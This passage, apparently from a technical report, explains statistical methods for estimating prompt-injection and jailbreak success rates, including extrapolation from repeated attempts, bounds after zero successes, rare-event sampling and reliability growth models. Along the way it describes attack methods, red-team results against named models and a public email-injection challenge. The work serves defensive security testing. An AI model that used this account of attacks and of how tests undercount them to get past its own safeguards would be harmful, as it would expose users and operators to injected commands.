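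SABER's largest error was about 6 percentage points, for a method that scrambles letters and capitalization in the request. It predicted an ASR@1,000 of 82.5%, and the true value was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which makes a system look safer than it is, and only two were too high. The Beta distribution also failed a standard check of fit in two combinations and was borderline in a third, the one with the 6-point error.

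The method doesn't need many attempts per scenario. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was 2.15 points for 50 attempts at each of 159 requests and 2.27 points for 200 attempts at each of 40. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts and no limit on the number of requests, the estimate of α was most precise with ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Extra money is therefore usually better spent on writing more scenarios than on making more attempts at each one.

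### An illustration with Opus 4.5

Anthropic didn't publish success counts for each scenario, so outsiders can't fit the Beta-binomial model to Opus 4.5, but the launch figures allow a rough calculation. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the share of scenarios still unbroken fell from 66.4% to 37.0%, a factor of 0.557, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25. Another drop by the same factor would leave 20.6% unbroken at 1,000 attempts, so the projected ASR@1,000 is about 79%. The same formula suggests that an attacker would need about 17,000 attempts per scenario to reach 90%.

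This calculation illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. It takes the exponent from two points, and the third point casts doubt on the model. A Beta distribution that matches the results at 1 and 10 attempts predicts a success rate of about 85% at 100, but the measured rate was 63%, so the extra attempts helped the attacker less than the model predicts.

One possible explanation is that some scenarios cannot be broken. A Beta distribution doesn't allow for these, so under it ASR@k always approaches 100% as k grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of scenarios has a success probability of exactly zero, so ASR@k levels off at 1 − π. If 37% of the scenarios were unbreakable by these attacks and each attempt at the rest succeeded 7.5% of the time, the success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. This matches the data almost perfectly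 with only two adjustable numbers. It also implies that ASR@1,000 would still be 63%.

Both explanations predict the same success rate at 100 attempts, but their predictions differ by 16 percentage points at 1,000. The second fits the three published figures better, but three figures are too few to decide between them, and the truth could be a mixture in which some scenarios are very hard but not impossible. Success counts for each scenario would help. If the second explanation were right, scenarios would fall into two clear groups after 100 attempts, one with no successes and one with about seven each.

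### Predicting the best attack instead of the average

SABER predicts how many scenarios an attacker will break, while *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how well the best of many attack texts will work. The second prediction matters more for an attacker who can practice in private, because one text that works half the time is more useful than a thousand that almost never work.

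Their method starts by measuring, for each text in a small test, the probability that the model misbehaves in response to it. It then extrapolates the highest of these probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a way to do so. The tester converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of texts above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line:

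log(share of texts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From 1,000 texts, they can estimate the score that only one text in 100,000 would exceed, then convert that score back into a probability.

They tried this on 100,000 machine-written requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The predictions came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, but most of these probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

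Those tests measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, which can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. A more realistic test sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers at least 100 times per request and looked for a key term. The forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of them were right about whether the best request would work more than half the time. Such forecasts are useful as a warning, but too rough to show that one version of a defense is slightly better than another.

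The researchers also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks on a fixed budget. They picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the one that won more often. Where the two differed more than a hundredfold, the researchers' choice was right 79% of the time.

The line depends on only ten texts, so an unlucky sample can shift it a lot. Using it to predict the success of later attacks also means assuming that they come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt.

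### When two versions swap places

The exponent differs between systems, so a system with a lower ASR than another at one attempt can have a higher ASR at 1,000. One clear example is Feng and colleagues' results for three jailbreaking methods against GPT-4.1-mini, all with the same judge. The single-attempt rates below follow from the fitted values of α and β.

| Method | α | β | ASR, one attempt | Measured ASR@1,000 |
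|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM (a model trained to write adversarial endings for a request) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 (a reasoning model that rewrites the request) | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 99.97% |
| Scrambled text | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 92.6% |

ADV-LLM is the best of the three for an attacker with one attempt and the worst for an attacker with 1,000. Scrambled text overtakes it by the 15th attempt. ADV-LLM's low α means it works very well on some requests and hardly ever on others, so repeating it helps little.

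The ranking of defenses can reverse in the same way. In one of Anthropic's computer-use tests, with thinking and safeguards off, single attempts succeeded 19.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35.4% against Opus 4.5. Within 200 attempts, the attacker broke 92.9% of scenarios on Sonnet and 85.7% on Opus. The 200-attempt percentages are multiples of one-fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 scenarios, and Opus led by only one. Still, Sonnet's large advantage at one attempt had clearly disappeared by 200.

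The launch chart has a milder example. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were nearly equal at one attempt, at 12.5% and 12.6%, but reached 92.0% and 87.8% at 100 attempts.

A developer could therefore choose whichever *k* makes the new version look better. Testers can prevent this by setting *k* before the test, based on the number of attempts the threat model allows.

### What breaks the extrapolation

SABER's forecast is too high when some scenarios are unbreakable, but it can also be too low when the attacker learns between attempts. SABER assumes that the thousandth attempt at a scenario is as likely to succeed as the first. An adaptive attacker can break through suddenly after a long run of failures, as in Deep and colleagues' experiments, so testers have to run all the attempts with such an attacker instead of forecasting the result from a small test.

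Extrapolation is even less reliable when the test method changes, because α and β describe a specific combination of attacker, defense, scenarios and judge. In Anthropic's original computer-use test, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking on, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic then had Gray Swan supply a stronger version of the attacker. Against the same model, without safeguards, it succeeded in 28.0% of single attempts and broke 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Extrapolating from the first test, even to two million attempts, would not have predicted the results of the second.

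The judge's false positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, a scenario that nobody can break has a 63% chance of appearing broken after 100 attempts. Feng and colleagues treat the judge as part of the system they are predicting, so SABER's predictions include the judge's mistakes. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scrambled-text method had an ASR@1,000 of 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. Anyone who reports ASR@k for a large *k* should have a person confirm at least one success in each scenario counted as broken.

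### What carries over from jailbreaks

SABER's derivation applies unchanged to prompt injection once scenarios replace harmful requests. It assumes that attempts are independent and that each scenario has a fixed success probability, with these probabilities following a Beta distribution. The average error of 1.66 points doesn't apply to prompt injection, because it was measured under much more favorable conditions.

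In all 12 of Feng and colleagues' combinations, 1,000 attempts were enough to break at least 72% of the requests. But against a good prompt injection defense, attacks may never succeed in most scenarios. The estimate of α then depends on the few scenarios where they do, and very hard scenarios look the same as impossible ones. Impossible scenarios are also more likely in prompt injection, because a system restriction can rule out an action completely. Injection tests also tend to be smaller. When Feng and colleagues cut their 159 requests to 40, about the size of Anthropic's coding test, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

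Testers can check the method on their own data before relying on it. With 200 attempts per scenario, they can fit the model to the first 20, predict ASR@200 and compare the prediction with the measured rate. If the prediction is far off, they should not trust a forecast for 2,000 attempts. A close match gives that forecast some support, provided the attacker doesn't change.

Some attackers don't care which scenario they break. A criminal who plants text in front of many users needs only one of them to have a vulnerable agent and task. Feng and colleagues show that the independence formula is correct if each attempt hits a scenario drawn at random and *p* is the average success rate. At the 5.06% average success rate from Anthropic's browser test, 100 such attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success, even though ten attempts at each scenario broke only 16.2% of the scenarios.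 The chance is lower if the attacker plants the same text everywhere, since a text that fails on one agent will tend to fail on others.

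## What zero or very few successes can show

Testers now often record no successes against the best-protected agents. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5, attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios and never succeeded when auto mode, the company's strongest set of safeguards, was on. Fitting a Beta-binomial model doesn't help here, because estimating how successes are spread requires some successes. But a result of zero still rules out high success rates, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on the rate.

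### The upper bound after zero successes

Suppose the attacker would break a share *p* of all scenarios like the ones in the test. A scenario drawn at random then resists with probability 1 − p, and all *n* scenarios resist with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when *p* is small the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The bound is therefore roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

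For 129 scenarios, the exact bound is 2.30% and the rule of three gives 2.33%. Opus 5's clean result is therefore compatible with an attacker who can break about one scenario in 44. (Some statistical software will print 2.8%, because it calculates a two-sided interval and reserves half of the 5% for the lower end.)

Calculating the bound from the 1,290 attempts instead would lower it to 0.23%, which is too optimistic because attempts at the same scenario are not independent. In the same test without safeguards, with the model reasoning before it acted, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. If those successes had been independent, attackers would have broken about 40 scenarios. They broke 11, with an average of more than four successes in each, and a scenario that resisted the first attempt usually resisted the other nine too.

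With zero successes, testers can't estimate how strongly attempts cluster within scenarios when auto mode is on, so the safe choice is to count scenarios. The 2.3% is then an upper bound on ASR@10, and also on the success rate per attempt, which can't be higher than ASR@10. The run without extended thinking also had no successes, but adding it doesn't lower the bound because it used the same 129 scenarios.

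The bound applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic chose the environments by hand, kept them out of training and made sure that the agent always saw the attack. That last condition makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, where the agent may never open a poisoned page. But the environments are not a random sample of what users do or what attackers try, and no formula can correct for that.

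If the judge misses some successes, testers should also divide the bound by the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of successes it catches. If it catches half, the bound rises from 2.3% to 4.6%. Anthropic used a program inside each environment to check whether the injection had worked, which is less likely to miss a success than an AI judge reading a transcript.

### Zero of 129 against one of 129

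With auto mode on, attackers broke one scenario on the older Claude Opus 4.8, succeeding once in 1,290 attempts. By the same reasoning, the upper bound on the share of scenarios broken is 3.6%. At that rate, attackers would break at most one of 129 scenarios only 5% of the time. The plausible rates for the two models overlap almost completely.

A paired comparison leads to the same conclusion. The models differed on only one scenario, and McNemar's test needs at least six such differences to reach the usual 5% threshold. Even if Opus 4.8's true rate were 1 in 129 and Opus 5's were zero, it would take about 1,000 scenarios to have an 80% chance of finding six. Anthropic could truthfully say that Opus 5 with auto mode stopped every attack and that its predecessor did not, but the same data would also fit two equally good versions, or a new one that was slightly worse.

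### A public challenge with 6,000 failures

More failed attacks don't necessarily justify a proportionally lower bound on the success rate. In June, Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people emailed an AI assistant to try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with short instructions not to reveal credentials or obey commands in emails. None of the roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%.

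The organizer's account makes that number hard to defend. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) covers the first 4,000 emails, which came from 1,600 senders. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant began skipping emails that looked like injections, and around the 500th it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Later attackers therefore faced an assistant that already expected injections, unlike one that receives a single malicious message among ordinary mail. All the attempts also targeted the same assistant and the same secret, so they test only one scenario.

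The participants weren't a random sample of attackers either. Most sent a single message and learned little from it, because the assistant rarely replied at length. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once.

Suppose one attacker in 10,000 has a technique that nearly always works, and everyone else fails. A challenge with 2,000 random participants would have an 82% chance of including no such attacker and therefore recording no successful attacks. If such an attacker later targets a real assistant, the attack will probably succeed. The bound applies to the average success rate of people like the participants, but security often depends on a rare attacker who did not take part.

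Similarly, Willison took the result as a sign that training has made injections much harder, but he still advised against deploying an agent where one successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

### How many failures a very low rate requires

A developer needs about 30,000 independent failed attacks to show that the success rate is below 1 in 10,000. Each successful attack raises the number required.

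| Successes observed | Independent attempts needed to put the 95% upper bound at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

Testers should choose the number of attempts in advance. If they keep extending the test until the bound looks good enough, the bound no longer has its stated 95% reliability.

If the claim is about scenarios in general, the 30,000 must be separate scenarios, but tests of agents usually have between 30 and a few hundred, and writing 30,000 by hand isn't practical. Engineers who study bridge collapses or network failures have the same problem. They use sampling methods that make the rare event happen more often, then correct their estimates to account for this.

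### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the original distribution of inputs, *f*, with another distribution, *g*, under which successes are common. The tester draws inputs from *g*, checks which ones succeed, and gives each success a weight of f(x) ÷ g(x), which is how much less often the original distribution would have produced it. The average of these weights, counting failures as zero, estimates the original probability:

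P(success) = average over x drawn from g of [f(x) ÷ g(x)] × s(x)

Here s(x) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose that *g* produces each successful input 100,000 times as often as *f* does, and that 100 of 1,000 draws from *g* succeed. The estimate is 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. Sampling directly from *f* would take about a million draws, on average, to produce one success.

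In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on very small language models with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and used each method to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, and they picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had only 65,536 model calls to estimate these probabilities, so with plain sampling most of the tokens would never appear as the top choice.

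They built *g* in two ways. One used gradients to make helpful tokens more likely at each position independently. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, with steps adapted from the GCG attack described earlier, so it could also find tokens that help only in combination. Both beat plain sampling and two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. The gradient method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

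Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding attacks can become an importance sampler, provided the tester can calculate the weights. Such a sampler therefore fails when the search fails. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled value that nobody can turn back into the input. A search for an input with a chosen hash would find nothing, so the estimated probability would be zero, although the true probability is easy to work out.

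### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It needs a score for how close each attempt came to success, and it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set a threshold at the median score and discard the half that fall below it.
3. Copy the survivors to get back to 1,000, then change the copies at random. The changes must follow the original distribution, and the program rejects any that take a copy below the threshold.
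4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches actual success.
5. Multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If half survive in each of 20 rounds, the estimate is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. In symbols, with thresholds L₁ to L_K, where L_K is success and L₀ is low enough that every input passes:

P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L₁ | score ≥ L₀) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1))

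Step 3 is awkward to apply to text because changing one word can completely alter a model's behavior. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally just before it chooses a token. Their score is the target token's margin over the most likely other token. They fit a distribution to activations from ordinary inputs and sample from it, so they don't have to search for actual text.

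The researchers used Wu and Hilton's small models and events. Importance sampling often failed on the rarest events by returning zero, and splitting failed this way less often. When the researchers penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for best on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. Safety testers may well prefer overestimates to underestimates.

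Splitting's estimates were centered closer to the truth, but they varied more across tokens than the older method's. Splitting can also find activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

### When the input is fixed and the output varies

A model can produce different outputs from the same input because it usually chooses its tokens partly at random. Several 2026 methods estimate how often one fixed input leads to a rare output. This setting is closer to prompt injection, where an attacker may expose thousands of agents to the same text.

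In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use an altered copy of the model as the substitute distribution *g*. They train the copy to produce the unwanted event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Without the penalty, the copy might learn one odd way to produce the event and miss the ways the original would use. They then sample from the copy and weight each output by how likely the original was to write it.

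The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Most events were the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in 10 to 50 tokens of output. On one set of GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. With only 128 samples, the method's estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability 95% of the time.

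Training the copy took another 38,400 samples per event, so the method is worthwhile only for very rare events. Even counting these samples, it was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for single tokens in the same range. But for one sequence of three tokens with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, it needed more than twice as many samples as plain sampling. A developer who wants to check a rate of 1 in 10,000 for one fixed attack may do better to run the attack 30,000 times.

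Other methods build the substitute differently or do without one:

- Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, push the model's activations in a harmful direction and can switch back to the normal model partway through an answer. According to Yang and colleagues, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000.
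- Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly cut a text short, let the model finish it again and favor versions with unusual scores. They estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The basic method needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could use it on a commercial product. But when Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000.
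- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort to the partly written outputs that seem most likely to end in the event. This made estimates more efficient and reliable on safety tasks, including with large modern models.

All of these methods can fail to sample one of the ways the event can occur. The estimate is then too low, even though the samples may look perfectly consistent. Yang and colleagues warn that their own check on the weights cannot detect this problem.

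### Attackers don't sample at random

Rare-event methods estimate a probability under a stated distribution of inputs or outputs, but an attacker has no reason to sample from that distribution. Suppose one in a billion random planted texts makes an agent send money. An attacker who finds one of those texts by searching can use it every time. Even a perfect estimate of the one-in-a-billion rate doesn't show how long the search would take, which a defender needs to know.

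The estimates are more useful when the distribution is one that occurs in practice. When an attacker sends one text to a million users, the remaining randomness comes from the agents and their circumstances. If the text succeeds once in 100,000 readings, about ten of those users will be victims. A developer who has recovered the text can use importance sampling to estimate that rate for a typical inbox, but the estimate may not hold for other inboxes.

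Rare-event estimates are also useful for comparing versions under a fixed attack generator, such as a language model with fixed instructions that writes attacks at random. If the generator's success rate falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million, an ordinary test of 10,000 attacks will probably show zero successes for both versions, whereas a good rare-event estimate could show the improvement. The improvement has to be large, though, because a halving would be undetectable with errors of a factor of ten or more on each estimate. The result also applies only to that generator, so it can't replace testing with adaptive attacks.

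### Borrowing evidence from earlier versions

Developers usually know something about a new version because they have tested its predecessors. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge through a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believed about the attack success rate before the test. The test results then update the prior.

A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the 95% upper bound after *n* scenarios without a success is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is again about 2.3% for Opus 5's 129 scenarios. The estimated chance that the next scenario would produce a success is 1 ÷ (n + 2), or 0.76%, by Laplace's rule of succession.

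A prior based on an earlier version can give a much lower bound. Suppose the old version resisted attacks in 1,000 other scenarios, and the tester counts each of those results as a fraction *w* of a new one. The bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1,000w + 1)).

| Weight given to each old result (w) | 95% upper bound for the new version after 0 of 129 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.47% |
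| 1 | 0.26% |

The bound falls almost ninefold without any extra tests of the new version. The new results are also little help in choosing among the weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, because under each of those priors a clean result in 129 scenarios was fairly likely in advance, with a probability from 44% to 89%. The choice therefore has to rest on how similar the versions are.

Models of the same generation can differ greatly. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers broke 9 of the 129 scenarios on Claude Sonnet 5 and 71 on Claude Mythos 5. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that engineers usually redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. A record of successful defense can similarly become obsolete when a developer replaces the model.

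Testers who don't trust themselves to write down a full prior can use conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software and robot safety. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method reports the most pessimistic result among all the priors that fit them. Suppose a tester is 80% sure that attackers can break at most 0.1% of scenarios, and wants to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 1%. The most pessimistic prior puts the 80% at exactly 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%, where it is hardest to rule out. After *n* scenarios without a success, the confidence that the rate is at most 1% is:

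0.8 × 0.999^n ÷ (0.8 × 0.999^n + 0.2 × 0.99^n)

With 129 scenarios this comes to 93%, and with 173 it reaches 95%. Without a prior, the tester would need 299 to reach 95%. The reduction is modest, and it still depends on whether the 80% was justified.

If one attack succeeds, the developer may fix the weakness and restart the count at zero. Restarting discards the evidence that the developer's process lets weaknesses through, although it looks cautious because it also discards all the earlier failed attacks, which count in the defense's favor. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) discusses this practice in software testing as one that people might assume is conservative.

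Testers should give old results the most weight when the change is small and could only have made attacks harder, such as a new rule that blocks payments to unknown recipients, and very little weight when the model is new or attackers have had months to improve. Whatever weight they choose, they should also publish the bound with *w* set to zero, so that readers can see how much of the claimed security comes from tests of the earlier version.

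## Fitting reliability growth models to successive versions

When a developer repairs every weakness that attackers find, the next one should take longer to find. Engineers use reliability growth models to measure this kind of improvement when they run a product until it fails, fix the fault and run it again. If failures come further apart, they can use the pattern to estimate how often the product would still fail. For a prompt injection defense, such a model could use the whole history of breaks and repairs to estimate how easily attackers would find another weakness.

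Reliability growth models use a count of distinct breaks, meaning weaknesses that an attacker has exploited for the first time. The attack success rate (ASR) instead includes every successful attempt. If an attacker succeeds 50 times with variations on one trick, all 50 successes count toward the ASR, but together they are only one break.

### Two formulas

The Goel-Okumoto model, published in 1979, assumes that a product starts with a limited number of faults. After *t* attempts, the formulas are:

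- Expected number of breaks so far: N × (1 − e^(−bt))
- Rate of new breaks per attempt: N × b × e^(−bt)

*N* is the number of weaknesses at the start, and *b* is the chance that one attempt finds a particular remaining weakness. Each repair leaves fewer weaknesses to find, so the rate of discovery falls and the total found levels off at *N*.

The Crow-AMSAA model takes its name from the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army agency where he worked. It uses a power law:

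- Expected number of breaks so far: (t ÷ η)^β
- Rate of new breaks per attempt: (β ÷ η) × (t ÷ η)^(β − 1)

The exponent β shows whether new breaks are becoming rarer (β below 1), arriving at a constant rate (β equal to 1) or becoming more common (β above 1). The scale η is the number of attempts at which the expected number of breaks reaches one. This model has no *N*, and its expected total rises without limit, though more and more slowly when β is below 1.

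Both are Poisson models. They assume that breaks arrive at random, at a rate that changes over time, and that one break doesn't make another more likely.

### An invented example

Suppose attackers make 4,000 attempts against a defense, and its developer repairs each weakness as soon as they exploit it. The attackers find 20 distinct breaks in their first 1,000 attempts. In the next three blocks of 1,000, they find 12, 9 and 8 new ones, bringing the total to 32, 41 and then 49.

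On a chart with logarithmic axes, the Crow-AMSAA curve is a straight line with slope β. Between 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, the slope is log(49 ÷ 20) ÷ log(4), or about 0.65. A line fitted to all four points has the same slope and an η of about 10 attempts.

The current rate is β times the average rate so far. That comes to 0.65 × 49 ÷ 4,000, or about 0.8 new breaks per 100 attempts. The average of 1.2 per 100 overestimates the current rate because it includes the early attempts that found the easy weaknesses. The formula predicts about 8 more breaks in the next 1,000 attempts.

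The Goel-Okumoto model fits the same counts about as well. Its best estimate of *N* is 67, which would leave 18 weaknesses, each with about a 1 in 3,000 chance of turning up on the next attempt. But any total from 49 to about 200 would fit the four counts acceptably, so the number left could be anywhere from none to about 150.

### A failure rate that never reaches zero

Under both models, the rate of new breaks eventually approaches zero. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubt that this holds for AI, because an AI algorithm may have built-in errors that nobody can remove. They point to a model that Bastani and Chen proposed in 1990, which adds together two independent Poisson processes. The failure rate declines in one and stays fixed in the other. If the declining part follows the Goel-Okumoto formula, the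 rate of new breaks is:

N × b × e^(−bt) + c

Here *c* is the part that repairs never reduce. In the invented example, the model fits well with 21 removable weaknesses, which attackers find quickly, and a constant rate of 7 new breaks per 1,000 attempts. All three models match the four counts to within about one break, but their forecasts differ greatly.

| Attempts | Breaks found | Crow-AMSAA | Goel-Okumoto | Bastani-Chen |
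|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 3,000 | 41 | 41 | 42 | 41 |
| 4,000 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 8,000 | not tested | 77 | 62 | 77 |
| 40,000 | not tested | 219 | 67 | 301 |

A developer who relied on the Goel-Okumoto column could claim that attackers had already found almost three quarters of the weaknesses, but under the Bastani-Chen column attackers will never run out of new ones to find. Another 4,000 attempts would probably show whether the Goel-Okumoto forecast was too low, but telling the other two models apart would take far more testing.

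For prompt injection, the most interesting number in these formulas is *c*, which corresponds to the residual attack success rate, the rate that remains after the developer has dealt with the known attacks. Blocking known tricks one by one eliminates the removable weaknesses but doesn't lower *c*. Lowering it probably takes a deeper change, such as preventing the agent from acting on untrusted text at all. Two versions could therefore show the same early decline in breaks but differ in how secure they are a year later.

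### What a new attack method does to the forecast

Now suppose that someone invents a new attack method after the 4,000th attempt, and the next 1,000 attempts produce 25 new breaks. The Crow-AMSAA model predicted 8, the Bastani-Chen version predicted 7, and the Goel-Okumoto model predicted 5. The Goel-Okumoto model also estimated that only 18 weaknesses remained, fewer than the 25 that attackers then found.

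Refitting the Crow-AMSAA model to all 5,000 attempts doesn't solve the problem. The exponent rises to 0.75, which still indicates improvement, and the estimated current rate is 1.1 new breaks per 100 attempts, while the true rate in the latest block was 2.5. The estimate is too low because the model averages the new method's high discovery rate with the lower rate of the old ones.

All three forecasts assume that later attempts will resemble earlier ones. A new attack method exposes a new set of easy weaknesses, so it starts its own steep curve. Testers can fit a separate curve to each method, starting at its first use. This estimates the current rate better, but no formula can predict when somebody will invent the next method, so the forecasts apply at best to known kinds of attack.

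### Why successes in the Arena rose in a straight line

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan's public competition, attacks kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate. Dziemian and colleagues plotted each model's cumulative successes against the number of attempts, and the lines were nearly straight. They take this as confirmation that even the more robust models remain vulnerable to persistent attackers.

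If nobody repairs anything during a test, total successes should rise in a nearly straight line as attempts increase. If 1% of attempts succeed against an unchanging model, 1,000 attempts produce about 10 successes and 10,000 produce about 100. Participants could also score repeatedly with small variations on one attack. In the Crow-AMSAA formula, β would be close to 1 whether the model had five weaknesses or 5,000. The straight lines are therefore no evidence that the supply of weaknesses is endless, and they don't show whether repairs would work.

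The bends in the lines are more informative. The curves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign 70B and Qwen3 VL 235B became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective techniques and begun reusing them. They link similar bends for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to attack templates that worked on many models. Someone who fitted a growth model to these successes could conclude that the defenses were getting worse, when it was actually the attackers who were getting better.

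To look for depletion, analysts would have to count each family of related attacks once, at its first success. The organizers gave the full data to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which could plot the cumulative count. The curve would probably flatten, since participants find the obvious families first, but this happens even when nobody repairs anything, so it would show only that new ideas were running out. To show that a defense had improved, testers also have to check that repaired weaknesses stay repaired.

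### How well the assumptions fit prompt injection

The Goel-Okumoto model needs a finite number of countable faults. A programming error is in a particular place in the code, so a programmer who corrects it can usually say that one fault is gone. In prompt injection, nobody knows where one weakness ends and the next begins. The count depends on how testers group attacks, since broad groups yield a handful of weaknesses that testers soon exhaust, and narrow groups yield new ones indefinitely. The Crow-AMSAA model doesn't need a finite total, but its exponent also depends on the grouping.

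Grouping also matters because the formulas treat breaks as independent, but people who find one weakness often find several related ones the same week. In *Software Security Growth Modeling*, Ozment tried seven growth models on 54 months of vulnerability reports for the operating system OpenBSD 2.2. The models passed their tests of fit only on data that excluded such dependent reports. Analysts of prompt injection would have to do the same with families of related attacks, and write down the grouping rule before they see the curve.

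The basic models also assume that repairs create no new faults. This is roughly true when a developer adds one rule to a filter, although a badly written rule can open a new hole. It is much less likely to be true when a developer retrains the language model, because training changes its behavior everywhere at once. New code keeps introducing faults in ordinary software too. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD over 22 years and 1,630 in the Firefox browser over nine years. The number of vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell in both products. In newly written code it rose and fell without a clear trend, so the products improved even though the programmers did not reliably write safer code.

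Retraining matters most when a developer fits one curve to several releases. It is safest to continue a curve through small repairs and start a new one when the model changes. Otherwise the fitted curve shows smooth progress where the real changes are jumps. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, for example, resistance to the strongest attacker barely changed between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, then jumped with 4 Argon. A smooth curve through the first three models could not have predicted that jump. Four releases are also very few points for a formula with two or three adjustable numbers, so comparing the latest two versions directly will usually be more reliable than fitting a trend.

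The fourth assumption is that testing resembles use. Reliability engineers describe use with an operational profile, a probability distribution of the inputs that a product will receive. If testers draw inputs from that distribution, the failure rate in the test is a fair estimate of the failure rate in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to ordinary tasks, such as coding, but distinguishes reliability from security, which requires an explicit threat model because an attacker chooses the inputs.

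Ordinary users keep sending the same kinds of requests after a repair, so the repair lowers the failure rate by as much as the fault used to contribute. But an attacker who notices that one trick has stopped working switches to another. A repair that would have blocked half of last month's successful attacks might therefore reduce next month's by much less than half. The failure rate from a growth model describes only the mix of attacks in the test, and testers should state what that mix was.

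### Do software vulnerabilities run out?

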